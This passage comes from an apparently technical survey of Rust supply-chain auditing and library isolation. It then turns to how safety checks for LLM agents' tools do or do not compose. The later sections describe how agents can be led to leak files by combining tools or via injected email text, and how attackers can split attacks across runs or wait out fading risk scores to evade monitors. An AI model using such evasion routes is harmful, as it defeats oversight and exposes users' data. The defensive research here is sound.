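Cargo Scan can also miss effects that are on its list. *Crustify* (2026) compares it with the Crustify project's own scanner on git2-rs, a crate that wraps a C library. Crustify's scanner found 674 calls to C functions, while Cargo Scan found 228. Many of the missing calls were inside macros, which are templates that the compiler turns into code. With an option that expands macros before the scan, Cargo Scan found 646. It also skipped some expressions in the 2024 edition of Rust's syntax, but gave a warning. Such omissions do more damage than false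 alarms because nobody reviews an effect that the tool doesn't report.

### Build scripts, updates and published code

A Rust crate can include a build script, a program that runs when the crate is built. Procedural macros, which generate code, also run then. Both have full access to the developer's machine, as purplesyringa points out in *No one owes you supply-chain security*, and just opening a project in an editor with rust-analyzer can start them. Hassnain and Stanford wrote a build script that replaces the Rust compiler with a wrapper. The wrapper can alter any program the developer builds later, and the change wouldn't appear in that program's source code. Mozilla's criteria cover what happens when a crate is compiled, but Cargo Scan doesn't yet analyse build scripts.

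Goregaokar (2026), in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, reports for Rust's security team that an attacker used this route on 20 August 2026. The attacker published a new version of the popular crate arrayref with a dependency called `proc-macro1`, whose build script downloaded malware. The team deleted the version after 86 minutes and believes the attacker had compromised the owner's computer or password. Anyone who built a program with that version ran the malware, whether or not the program ever called arrayref.

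An auditor who read only the library code of `proc-macro1` would have found nothing wrong. According to SafeDep's *Malicious Rust Crate arrayref Runs a Build-Time Payload* (2026), that code was a genuine copy of the widely used crate `proc-macro2`, and the attack was entirely in the build script. The attacker had also withdrawn several older versions of arrayref, so Rust's package manager advised developers to move to a version that was still available, and the newest of those was malicious.

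Someone who compared the two versions of arrayref would have had a good chance of noticing the attack. McCarthy and Read (2026) note in *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* that `proc-macro1` was the first dependency the crate had added in ten years. Cargo-vet would also have rejected the update in a project that required an audit of each version. A project that had approved the owner's releases in advance would have accepted the new arrayref, but `proc-macro1` came from a different account and would still have failed the check. The attacker could have avoided that failure by putting the build script in arrayref itself. The check also comes too late for a developer who has already built the update locally.

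Approving a publisher in advance means trusting the security of that person's computer as well as their judgement. In September, Harvey (2026) warned in *Be alert*, on behalf of the crates.io team, about a campaign against the owners of popular crates. The attackers arrange a video call about a job or a contract, then get the owner to install supposedly missing audio software.

An audit can also cover the wrong copy of the code. Many people read a crate's source on a site such as GitHub, but the package manager downloads a separate copy from crates.io. The two can differ, sometimes for legitimate reasons, such as code that the author generates just before publishing. In 2024, a Rust Foundation employee compared the two copies for the most popular crates. lawngno.me's *999 crates of Rust on the wall* reports that the current versions of 826 crates matched exactly. Most of the others couldn't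 be compared, usually because the published crate didn't record which state of the repository it came from, or because that state could no longer be found. Of all 33,085 versions of these crates, 8 definitely differed, and none of those was malicious. Cargo-vet avoids the problem by showing auditors the copy from crates.io.

### How doubt adds up

Even a careful reviewer sometimes approves code that is wrong. Suppose a program has 50 audited parts, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that the audit missed. The chance that at least one part is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

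P(at least one error) ≤ 50 × 0.01 = 50%.

This limit holds however the errors are related. If they are independent, the exact figure is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

If all the parts are right or wrong together, the chance of at least one error stays at 1%. Real audits fall between this case and fully independent errors. Reviewers who rely on the same scanner share its blind spots, so their errors are more likely to occur together. The chance of at least one error is then lower than with independent errors, but when errors do occur, they tend to affect several parts.

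Confidence in an audited program therefore falls as it adds more audited parts, whereas RustBelt's proofs lose nothing as a program adds more proved libraries. If errors are independent, 99% confidence in each of 50 parts gives only about 60% confidence in the whole. The same calculation gives a 98% chance of at least one error among Firefox's 406 crates. Adding up the chances of error in 50 parts guarantees at most a 1% chance of any error only if each part's chance is about 0.02% or less.

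Reviewing fewer parts helps if the parts left out are harmless. If each package independently has a 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 16% for the 17 packages that Cargo Scan selected in the hyper audit, compared with 26% for all 30. But the 16% figure assumes that Cargo Scan missed nothing harmful in the other 13. Splitting the same code into more units doesn't by itself increase the risk, because each unit contains less that could be wrong.

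The 1% is only an illustration, and for some crates it is probably too optimistic. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes 22 audits by AI agents of 19 crates, most of which wrap C or C++ libraries or the operating system. The audits confirmed 269 faults. Of these, 213 were cases of undefined behaviour, an average of 11 per crate. Many of these crates have tens of millions of downloads or more, so heavy use had not removed the errors. One would expect wrappers around C to have the most errors, so the average doesn't apply to Rust crates in general. It also describes crates as published, not crates that had just passed a careful audit.

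Many developers choose crates by popularity and reputation. *Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a calculation. The tool gives each assumption a penalty and looks for the set with the lowest total penalty that implies a crate is safe. In the paper's example, a text-search crate by Alice depends on a crate by Bob. Trusting Alice has a penalty of 20, and trusting Bob has a penalty of 5. Two further assumptions, at 10 each, connect that trust to the safety of the two crates, for a total of 45. Relying on the crate's many downloads would have a penalty of 50, so the tool chooses the argument based on trust in Alice and Bob.

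As in the calculation with 50 parts, the doubts along a chain of dependencies add up. But the costs aren't probabilities, and Hassnain and colleagues set the default values by trial and error. They tested the tool on 592 crate versions with published security advisories, hiding the advisories from it. It rated most of the versions safe or of low severity. About three-quarters of the crates with advisories were among the top 10% by downloads, and the tool counts popularity in a crate's favour. Some advisories reported only that nobody maintained the crate anymore, so not every favourable rating was a missed vulnerability.

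If a second, independent reviewer catches nine out of ten of the errors that the first one missed, the chance that a part still contains an error falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that any of the 50 parts does falls to at most 5%. Google has a special grade for crates that two experts in unsafe Rust have examined, but cargo-vet can't yet require approval from several organisations. The alternative is to reduce the number of parts that need an audit, for instance by running unreviewed libraries behind a barrier that limits the damage their errors can do.

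## Isolating untrusted libraries from a Rust program

A program can trust the unsafe code in an audited crate because someone vouches for it, but many libraries have nobody who can do that. The developers of Tock, an operating system for small devices such as security chips, wrote its kernel in Rust and at first allowed only one outside crate, the standard library's `core`. *Tock* (2026), a retrospective on the project, explains that this rule was impractical for cryptography, which developers shouldn't rewrite when well-maintained libraries exist. It describes trust in third-party libraries as an open research problem.

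The alternative to auditing a library is to put it behind a barrier that keeps the program sound whatever the library does. Someone then has to check the barrier, but not the library. Each additional audited library adds to the chance that an audit missed something, whereas one barrier design can isolate 50 libraries. But a flaw in that design would expose the program to all 50.

### Why separate memory is not enough

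A C library normally shares its memory with the Rust program that calls it and can write anywhere in it. *Building Bridges* (Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues) gives the example of an encryption function written in C. If the recorded length of a `Vec` happens to lie just before its contents, the function changes that length when it writes one position too early. Safe Rust code can then read past the end of the `Vec`.

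The obvious barrier is to give the library its own area of memory and have the processor block access to everything else. This stops the stray write, but the library can still cause undefined behaviour through what it returns. A Rust Boolean takes up one byte, which must hold 0 or 1. Many C programs use an ordinary integer instead, so a C function might report success by returning 2. Suppose the Rust program stores the result in this type:

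```rust
enum Message<'a> {
    Encrypted(bool, &'a [u8]),
    Unencrypted(CString),
}
```

A `Message` holds either encrypted data with a success flag or unencrypted text. To save space, the compiler can record which one it holds in the flag's byte, where 0 or 1 means `Encrypted` and 2 means `Unencrypted`. If the C function returns 2 for the flag, the program stores an encrypted message and later reads it back as unencrypted text. It interprets the address of the encrypted data as part of a text object, and may then read freed memory. This can happen even though the library stays within its own area of memory. Compiler optimisations often hide the fault in an example this simple, but the behaviour is still undefined.

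Shared memory causes another problem. The encryption function can work in place and return the address of the original data. The Rust code then has a mutable reference and a read-only reference to the same bytes, which breaks Rust's aliasing rule. Rust also assumes that data behind an ordinary read-only reference doesn't change, but the library could change it during the next call.

### How Omniglot checks what a library returns

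Schuermann and colleagues built Omniglot, a framework that lets Rust programs call unmodified C libraries. Omniglot loads a library into its own area of memory and keeps the library out of Rust's memory. Rust code may read and write in the library's area, so shared data goes there.

If a C function is supposed to return a Boolean, Omniglot treats the result as a byte that might not be a valid Boolean. It checks the byte and gives the caller either a Boolean or an error.

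The method `upgrade` checks that an address is properly aligned and that the whole object lies inside the library's memory. If both are true, Rust may write there. Before Rust reads a value, `validate` also checks its bits, for example that text is valid UTF-8. `validate` can't check Rust references, because their bits don't show where they came from or how long they remain valid. Instead of a reference, the program can give the library an identifier and keep the real object in Rust's memory.

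A check is useful only until the memory changes. Suppose the library returns two overlapping addresses, and Rust treats one as a Boolean and the other as an integer. The Boolean passes its check, then Rust writes 7 to the integer, and the Boolean is no longer valid. Another call to the library could do the same damage. Omniglot uses Rust's borrowing rules to prevent this. In outline:

```rust
let flag = pointer.upgrade(&alloc)?.validate(&access)?;
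lib.step(&mut alloc, &mut access);
println!("{:?}", flag); // The compiler rejects this use.
```

The object `access` represents the right to use the library's memory. `validate` borrows it for reading for as long as the program uses `flag`. Calling the library requires a mutable reference to `access`, which Rust doesn't allow during that borrow, so the programmer has to validate the flag again to use it after the call. `alloc` works the same way for memory that might be removed from the library's area. The compiler does this part of the checking, so it takes no time when the program runs.

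### Omniglot on Tock and Linux

The Tock version relies on a hardware unit in RISC-V processors that limits which memory code can reach. The library runs with fewer privileges than the kernel and can't start threads or make ordinary system calls. Schuermann and colleagues designed this version to keep the kernel sound even if the library is malicious.

The Linux version uses Intel's memory protection keys. Each page of memory carries one of 16 keys, and a processor register determines which keys the running code may use. Changing the register is fast because it doesn't involve the operating system. However, a malicious library can escape by making system calls that change the memory layout. It could also leave a thread running that changes data after the Rust code has checked it. Developers therefore have to inspect the library for such behaviour or block the system calls it would need. Developers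 who rely on inspection are again vouching for the library, though for much less than its full memory safety.

The researchers tested three libraries on each system. Times are in microseconds:

| Library and task | System | Direct call | Isolation only | Isolation and checks | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoLib, authenticate 4 kB | Tock | 9,105 | 9,145 | 9,145 | 0.4% |
| LittleFS, write and read a file | Tock | 3,115 | 3,743 | 3,764 | 20.8% |
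| LwIP, answer a network packet | Tock | 51.7 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 57.3% |
| Brotli, compress and restore 1 kB | Linux | 3,120 | 3,140 | 3,140 | 0.6% |
| libsodium, hash 32 kB | Linux | 51.6 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 3.5% |
| libpng, decode a small image | Linux | 353 | 398 | 401 | 13.7% |

Isolation causes most of the slowdown. The checks add at most 3.4% to the running time with isolation. LwIP slows down most because it handles a small packet so quickly that switching in and out of the library adds noticeably to the total time. Checking byte arrays adds no time, since every byte is valid, but checking 8 kB of text takes 71 microseconds on Linux because Omniglot has to examine all of it.

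Programmers also have to rewrite their calls to use Omniglot's interface. The libpng library needed a C wrapper too, because it handles errors by jumping out of a function instead of returning normally.

### What Omniglot still has to trust

The trusted core includes the Rust compiler, the isolation hardware, the tool that generates the interfaces and about 7,000 lines of Omniglot code. It also includes any unsafe code in the main program that bypasses Omniglot's types. The program's safe code wouldn't have to be trusted if the type checker were correct, but the bug behind cve-rs shows that it isn't.

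Omniglot has no proof like RustBelt's. Schuermann and colleagues designed the checks around the kinds of undefined behaviour known at the time.

A library can return a value that is valid for its type but wrong. Omniglot ensures that a Boolean is either true or false, but a library that checks signatures could still return true for a forged signature. An agent's tool can likewise return a false answer that fits its schema.

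### Memory keys in Galeed and sandboxes in WebAssembly

Galeed, a system tested on parts of the Firefox browser, also uses Intel's keys. Rivera (2021), in *Preserving Memory Safety in Safe Rust during Interactions with Unsafe Languages*, describes how Galeed puts Rust's heap, the memory a program requests while running, under one key. The program turns off access to the heap before each call to C++ and restores it afterwards. This adds about 50 processor cycles per call and slows the Firefox component that reads user preferences by less than 1% on average.

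When C++ code legitimately needs Rust's data, Galeed passes it a number, called a pseudo-pointer, instead of a memory address. To add 5 to a stored value, the C++ code calls one Rust function to read it and another to write the result. Rust checks that the number is still in use and that the new value has the right type. A forged number might expose or alter the wrong data, but it can't corrupt memory. *Keeping Safe Rust Safe with Galeed* (Rivera, Mergendahl and colleagues, 2021) reports that each read or write takes about three times as long as with an ordinary pointer, or roughly 100 extra cycles.

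The thesis describes two prototypes that Rivera had not yet combined. They don't protect Rust's stack, where functions keep their local variables, and malicious C++ code could turn access back on. In the Firefox test, the barrier stopped C++ from changing Rust's heap but not from reading it. Switching keys also doesn't guard against an invalid return value.

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format, originally for web browsers, that confines code to its own block of memory. *Fine-grained Library Sandboxing for Rust Ecosystem* (Zhou, 2023) presents RLBox-Rust, which translates a C library into WebAssembly and then back into C with the confinement built in. An ordinary compiler then turns that C code into machine code. Values from the library have the type `Tainted<T>`, and the program must check them as it takes them out of the sandbox.

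In Zhou's tests, encoding JPEG images took 30% longer and decoding them 32% longer. For the compression library zstd, compression took 41% longer and decompression 37% longer. Memory keys mainly add time when the program enters or leaves a library. A software sandbox can also slow down the library's own work, but it doesn't need special hardware. The two sets of figures come from different libraries and machines, so they don't show exactly how much either method slows a program down. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020) reports that Firefox's developers had already put the font library libGraphite in a WebAssembly sandbox in the released browser.

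A barrier around only C or unsafe code doesn't stop a malicious Rust crate whose safe code exploits a compiler bug. *SandCell* (Zhang, Gülmez and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets developers sandbox whole crates, including their safe code. Each sandboxed crate can have its own compartment. If all unsafe code shared one compartment, an error in a C parser could expose the keys held by a cryptography library. SandCell can also create a new sandbox for every call, so that an attacker who sends a request to a web server can't read data left over from another user's request.

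### When Rust itself is the barrier

Some researchers have tried to avoid this overhead by relying on Rust's own rules for isolation. *Isolation in Rust* (2021) explains that this is attractive because Rust's ownership model lets isolated parts of a system pass data to each other with little overhead. But Rust guarantees only the absence of undefined behaviour, and isolation often needs more than that.

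In *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems*, Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues (2026) call the additional requirements incidental properties. These hold in a program made entirely of safe code, but sound unsafe code may break them. One such property is that data behind a read-only reference never changes, but `RefCell` is designed to let it change.

RedLeaf, an experimental operating system written in Rust, can recover when one of its parts crashes. A part may own data or receive a read-only reference to it. After a crash, RedLeaf cleans up only the data that the part owned, on the assumption that the part couldn't have changed anything else.

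Tiffany and colleagues wrote a scheduler, the part that chooses which thread runs next, without any unsafe code of its own. The RedLeaf kernel shares its list of waiting threads with the scheduler inside a `RefCell`. If the scheduler removes a thread and then crashes, RedLeaf doesn't undo the removal, and that thread never runs again. The program has no undefined behaviour, and `RefCell` did what its documentation allows.

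RustBelt's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its sharing predicate for `RefCell` permits changes to shared data. RedLeaf needed a property that the libraries' developers had never agreed to preserve.

The researchers confirmed similar failures in six other systems. One was Sesame, which some of them had built to keep private data from leaking out of web applications. Sesame puts the data in a container with private fields, but the researchers wrote a library whose unsafe code reads those fields. An application that used the library could log a student's homework answer despite a policy against logging it, and Miri found no undefined behaviour.

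Forbidding all unsafe code, including in dependencies, would prevent these failures but exclude most useful programs. Forbidding it only in the top-level code would still allow `RefCell`. Tiffany and colleagues built Sniffer, a tool that looks for unsafe operations that could break a particular property of particular types. Sesame's homework application and its dependencies contain 33,735 unsafe regions, and the code that handles a submission can reach 9,982 of them. Sniffer flagged 12 calls, of which one was the real leak and the rest were false alarms. A person could review that many, but the result comes from one application. For RedLeaf, the researchers could test only short excerpts.

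### Tratt's mutually distrusting components

The software that builds Laurence Tratt's website uses 20 libraries directly and 181 in total. An operating system isolates processes from one another, but these libraries all run in the same process, so any of them could search its memory for passwords and send them over the internet. *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* (Tratt, 2025) proposes dividing such a program into components that don't trust one another, each with only the permissions it needs. An image decoder, for example, would have no access to the network or to memory that holds passwords. Components would communicate in a tightly specified way and ignore any component that broke the rules.

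This requires more than Omniglot provides. Omniglot protects a Rust program from a library but not the library from the program. On Linux, the library can still use the network unless developers block it. Intel's 16 keys are also too few for each of 181 libraries to have its own at the same time.

Speed is one obstacle to isolating a library. Tratt estimates that communication between ordinary processes is five to seven orders of magnitude slower than communication within one. Schuermann and colleagues measured a smaller gap for calls that do no work. A direct call took 14 nanoseconds, a call through Omniglot's Linux version took 99, and one through Sandcrust, which puts the library in a separate process, took about 10,900. The Sandcrust call was about 800 times slower than the direct call, still too slow for libraries that a program calls constantly.

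Components would also have to be nearly as easy to use as today's libraries. Tratt thinks this requires new programming languages, while the speed problem requires changes to hardware and operating systems. He thinks WebAssembly partly solves the speed problem but doesn't address ease of use. CHERI, a processor design whose pointers carry permissions, can divide a process into compartments. He considers it better at containing accidents than attacks, because one programming mistake can give malicious code a permission it shouldn't have. He also doesn't expect anyone to convert existing software automatically, since most of it lacks the information needed to secure it this way.

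## Theorems on combining an agent's tools

Isolation limits the harm that a faulty library can do, but tools that work as intended can still do harm together. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads private files and another that sends mail. Neither tool can leak a file by itself, because the file reader can't send anything and the mail tool can't access the files. But the agent can use both to read a file and mail it to a stranger.

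### Why safe tools can be unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this observation into a theorem. The model consists of capabilities, meaning things a system can do, and rules that state which capabilities together produce others. A rule fires only when all its conditions are present. The example needs three capabilities:

- *R*: the agent can read private files;
- *M*: the agent can send mail to anyone;
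- *L*: private data can leave the machine.

The only rule is {*R*, *M*} → {*L*}, and *L* is the forbidden outcome.

The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything reachable from it. To compute it, one starts with the set, adds the results of every rule whose conditions are present, and repeats until nothing changes. Here,

cl({*R*}) = {*R*}, cl({*M*}) = {*M*}, cl({*R*, *M*}) = {*R*, *M*, *L*}.

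A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's theorem states that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The proof is a single example, in which {*R*} and {*M*} are both safe but their union isn't.

The failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, each reachable capability could be reached by a chain of rules starting from a single capability in one of the two sets. That set could then have reached the outcome alone.

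Safety does carry over from a combination to its parts, as *Runaway Reaction* (2026) points out, because the combination can do everything its parts can. The paper concerns skills, which are packages of capabilities that users add to an agent, and counts the sequences in which an agent could use those capabilities. A skill with two capabilities allows four sequences: either one alone, or both in either order. Two such skills with no capability in common allow 64 sequences together. Someone who vets each skill separately examines only eight of the 64.

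The application to agents is new, but Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not. Logicians have long known that rules with joint conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions that look harmless.

The example also refutes a simple reading of the hypothesis drawn from Rust, because the leak happens even though both of the hypothesis's conditions hold. The file reader returns the right file, the mail tool delivers the right message, and both calls pass through the checking layer. If the layer checks each call separately, there is no reason for it to block either one. Preventing the leak requires either a layer that takes earlier calls into account or a stricter interface for one of the tools.

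Spera's claim that better component design cannot repair the failure holds only while the capabilities and rules stay fixed. For example, a mail tool that can send mail only to its owner's address doesn't provide *M*, so the rule never fires. RustBelt's theorem is consistent with Spera's because it requires much more of a library than being harmless on its own.

### What the closure calculation can certify

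Closure is most useful when the dangerous combination isn't obvious. Suppose an agent can read private files (*R*), look up passwords (*P*) and use a web browser (*W*). With a password and a browser it can log in to a webmail account, which gives a second rule, {*P*, *W*} → {*M*}. If the agent starts with {*R*, *P*, *W*}, this rule adds *M*, and *R* and *M* then add *L*. No two of the three capabilities reach *L* under these rules, so a reviewer who checked the tools in pairs would miss the leak.

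Spera proves that a plan for reaching an outcome exists exactly when the outcome is in the closure. Computing the closure takes time roughly proportional to the total size of the rules, so software can recompute it whenever someone adds a tool. This matters for protocols like MCP, whose servers may change their list of tools.

The certificate is reliable only if the list of rules is complete. The list above is incomplete because a web request can itself carry data. An agent with a file reader and a browser could put a private document's contents into the address of a page on an attacker's server. The missing rule is {*R*, *W*} → {*L*}. Without it, the calculation certifies {*R*, *W*} as safe and gives no sign that a rule is missing.

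The model also assumes that an agent never loses a capability it has gained. The surrounding software could prevent the leak by disabling the mail tool as soon as the agent reads a private file, but the closure of the agent's original capabilities would still contain *L*. The calculation also leaves out the recipient, the text of the message and the user's permission, so it would flag nearly every office assistant that can read documents and send mail. "Unreachable" is a guarantee if the rules are complete, but a "reachable" result only means that someone has to look more closely.

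Spera found joint conditions in 383 of 900 tool sequences (42.6%) from two public benchmarks. The share was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other. Most such conditions are ordinary. In Spera's example of planning a trip, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The figure shows that a map of one-to-one dependencies describes many real tasks badly, but it isn't the share of tasks that contain a dangerous combination. In the benchmark with the higher share, an automatic rule identified the joint conditions. The paper lists a repeat of the analysis on two more benchmarks as pending.

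### A small risk taken many times

Closure concerns what an agent can do at all. Agents also repeat their work, and some now run unattended, taking up one task after another. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, consider a safeguard that fails in 5% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in fourteen runs is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

A safeguard that works 95% of the time is therefore more likely than not to fail at least once in fourteen runs. The chance of failure compounds over runs in the same way that doubt compounds across audited parts.

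Without independence, the answer could be between 5% and 70% by the same reasoning. Wu and colleagues also prove that, even without independence, the chance of a failure within *n* runs is at least 1 − 0.95ⁿ if each run has at least a 5% chance of failure whatever happened in earlier runs.

That condition is often false. A fixed filter that blocks a message once will block it every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. In the researchers' own tests of a safeguard that starts afresh in each run, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of five-run episodes and in 6.2% of both ten-run and twenty-run episodes. A constant risk per run that produced 2.9% over five runs would have produced about 11% over twenty. Repetition adds most to the risk when each run gives the attacker a new opportunity.

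### Attacks spread across runs

Many safeguards discard the information they have gathered when a run ends, but the agent keeps its notes, so an attacker can spread an attack over several runs. Suppose an email on Monday leads the agent to store half of a web address in its notes, and a document on Tuesday supplies the other half. Neither half looks dangerous, but on Wednesday the agent joins them and sends a file to that address.

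Whether a check can catch this depends on its input. Wu and colleagues compare an attack with a harmless series of runs and assume that the check's input over the whole series has the same probability distribution in both cases. The check then raises an alarm equally often in both, so to catch 90% of such attacks, it would have to raise a false alarm in 90% of the harmless series. A more capable model doesn't help, because its input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two cases.

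The assumption is strong, and forgetting alone doesn't make it true. On Wednesday the agent recalls both halves of the address, so a check that reads the recalled notes might detect them. If the observations are indistinguishable, storing more of the same ones wouldn't help. The check would need different evidence, such as a record of where each note came from.

Another repair is to carry a risk score from one run to the next and let it fade. An attacker can then wait for the score to drop. Suppose suspicious behaviour raises the score to 0.8, each quiet run multiplies it by 0.7, and the software blocks sensitive actions while the score is at least 0.5. The score is 0.56 after one quiet run and 0.392 after two. When Wu and colleagues tested these numbers, the attack never succeeded after one quiet run and succeeded 97% of the time after two. A score that never faded stopped the attack, but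 an attacker can raise such a score on purpose to keep the agent from working. In a test of that kind, the agent never completed all its tasks.

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on damage that doesn't grow with the number of runs. It covers unauthorised actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, and has three premises:

- every such action passes through one gate, with at most *m* of them in a run or between two checks of the counter;
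- a counter of detected violations never goes down, and the agent stops when it reaches *B*;
- if a run contains an unauthorised action that the written rules permit, a reviewer notices with probability at least *δ* and stops the agent.

With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and *δ* = 0.5, the counter may be at 2 when the software checks it, and two more violations can follow before the next check, so at most *B* + *m* − 1 = 4 actions can break the written rules. The reviewer notices an action that the rules wrongly permit after an average of at most 1/*δ* = 2 runs that contain one. Each of those runs can contain two such actions, which adds at most *m*/*δ* = 4 on average. The expected total is therefore at most 8, however many times the agent runs.

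Eight unauthorised payments may still be too many. The first part of the limit doesn't depend on a language model, so it holds even if the attacker controls the reviewer. The second part depends on *δ*, which no finite set of tests can establish against every attacker. If someone finds a kind of action that the reviewer never notices, the second part no longer holds.

### Contracts that fit together

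Safety can survive composition if each component's specification includes what the component assumes about its surroundings. An assume-guarantee contract states these assumptions and what the component guarantees in return. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a refund agent's contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and, under that assumption, requires the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. If the policy service's own contract guarantees valid authorisation, the agent's assumption is met, and nobody needs to examine the agent and the service together.

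Contracts can also prevent the leak. The file reader guarantees that it labels private text as private. The mail tool assumes that the labels are correct and guarantees that it won't send private text to outsiders. But text passes from one tool to the other through the language model, which can reword a private document. The surrounding software therefore has to guarantee that the label survives, for instance by treating everything the model writes after reading the document as private.

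An attack can succeed even when every check passes, if there is a gap between the contracts. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment request that identifies the merchant by a short name. A policy checker approves the request. Another program must then replace the name with a bank account number, but it inserts the attacker's account and signs the result. The request passes the final check because it has a valid signature and is a permitted kind of payment. The signature shows only which program produced the request, so the check doesn't detect the wrong account.

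Zheng and Yang therefore add to each contract the fields a component must leave unchanged and the changes it may make. Here, a trusted directory has to confirm that the account belongs to the merchant. If the directory is wrong, the payment still goes to the wrong account.

### A bound when guarantees can fail

Many contracts for agents hold only most of the time. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the example of a care-home robot that follows plans written by a language model. The first layer checks each plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules, the second checks whether current conditions allow the plan, and the third controls the robot's movements. Let *U*, *O* and *F* be the events that the first, second and third layers meet their guarantees. The robot is safe if all three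 occur.

The researchers assign them illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the chances of failure are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. As with audited parts, the chance of at least one failure can't exceed their sum, which gives

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.77.

This holds even when one language model serves several layers and its errors affect them all. A better figure is possible if someone measures each layer on the cases that the earlier layers handled correctly:

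P(safe) = P(*U*) × P(*O* | *U*) × P(*F* | *U* and *O*) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857.

The vertical bar means "given that". This formula also holds without independence. Its result is higher because, in the example, the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later.

Both calculations rest on premises that the arithmetic doesn't establish. The three guarantees together must be enough for safety, each layer's guarantee must satisfy the next layer's assumptions, and the probabilities must describe the cases the robot will meet. Replacing the language model requires measuring the probabilities again, and Bensalem and colleagues regard reliable measurement as an open problem because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones.

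An attacker can also choose the cases. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which language models failed to recognise about 12% of requests outside their permitted scope, and about 71% of disguised ones. A bound of 0.77 for ordinary requests therefore provides little information about how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### A guarantee for every agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that uses formal proofs instead of probabilities. An agent must attach a proof to every tool call, showing that the agreed conditions will hold during and after the call whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock works out the statement that needs proving, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The agent can reach the outside world only through the Airlock.

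In their example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. These conditions hold at the start because the agent has done nothing yet. Every accepted call preserves them, so they hold after any number of calls.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and tries to book a room for 1,200. The total would be 2,100, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the call. If an email contains an instruction to send the passport to some other address, no valid proof exists for that call either, so the Airlock blocks it without having to detect that the email is an attack.

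The theorem covers every agent, including a malicious one, which makes it the closest counterpart to RustBelt's statement about every safe client. Since the agent can't be trusted, the guarantee depends on a trusted core that includes the proof checker, the Airlock and the descriptions of what the tools do. If the booking service charges a fee that its description omits, spending can exceed 2,000 euros even though every proof is valid.

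Someone also has to write the conditions correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safe behaviour. In one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review also found that checks on running agents gave guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. Its search ended in May 2026, before Ciliberto and colleagues published a guarantee in October that covers a whole contract, though only for one agent under one contract.

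### Does a tool's duty hold for every caller?

Rust's argument for composition depends on four conditions that an agent may not meet. The first is that a component's duties don't depend on its caller. `byte_at` is safe for every position a program might pass it. A file tool can meet the same standard by refusing all access outside one folder, as rust-embed now does, whether the request comes from a careful user or a hijacked model.

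*PACE* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because the behaviour relevant to security depends on context. The same tool description can lead to different actions depending on the user's request, the other tools' results and any text an attacker has planted, and no audit can list all these contexts.

RustBelt covers an endless list of possible callers with a condition on the values they may pass. The same approach works for an agent's tool as long as the tool's duty concerns arguments and effects. It fails for a duty such as "the text this tool returns must not lead the model to do harm", because nobody has a condition on text that separates harmless from harmful for every model and every situation.

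### Does the checker see every interaction?

Safe Rust code can corrupt memory by writing to a special file on Linux, even though the compiler checks all the safe code in a program. Agents have many more ways around a check. An agent can send the same private document out of a company by email, a web request, a command line or a message to another agent. Zheng and Yang therefore argue that complete mediation has to cover every route to an effect, since blocking one tool by name leaves the other routes open.

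Some interactions also happen outside the part of the system that the checker monitors. In a case from *AgentRFC* (2026), an agent's software connects to server A, which forwards requests to server B without disclosing it. An attacker who controls text on server B can get it to the agent through server A, and the agent's software can't check where the text came from. If the checker controls the agent's outgoing actions, it can still block a resulting forbidden payment. But if it monitors only server A, it can't apply a rule such as "ignore text from server B".

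This premise is the most practical of the four because developers can make it true by construction. They can run the agent in a sandbox whose only exit is the checker, as Ciliberto and colleagues do. The sandbox does not control what happens inside an external service.

### Can one component be blamed?

When a λRust program has undefined behaviour, at least one library in it has failed to satisfy its interface. People may disagree about which interface was right, as they did over `Rc` and scoped threads, but there is a particular run in which something went wrong. For agents, it is not certain that any component failed to satisfy its interface, or that there is a particular run in which something went wrong.

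An agent's actions can break a rule together even when each one is permitted. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action it took was permitted. A checker that added up the disclosures stopped all of these failures and blocked none of the harmless runs.

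Other violations can be detected only by comparing runs. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the busy hour is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the calendar has the same free hours, but the busy hour is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own because both slots are free. But the offers differ only because the reason for the busy hour affects the answer, and an outsider who knows this can learn something about the reason.

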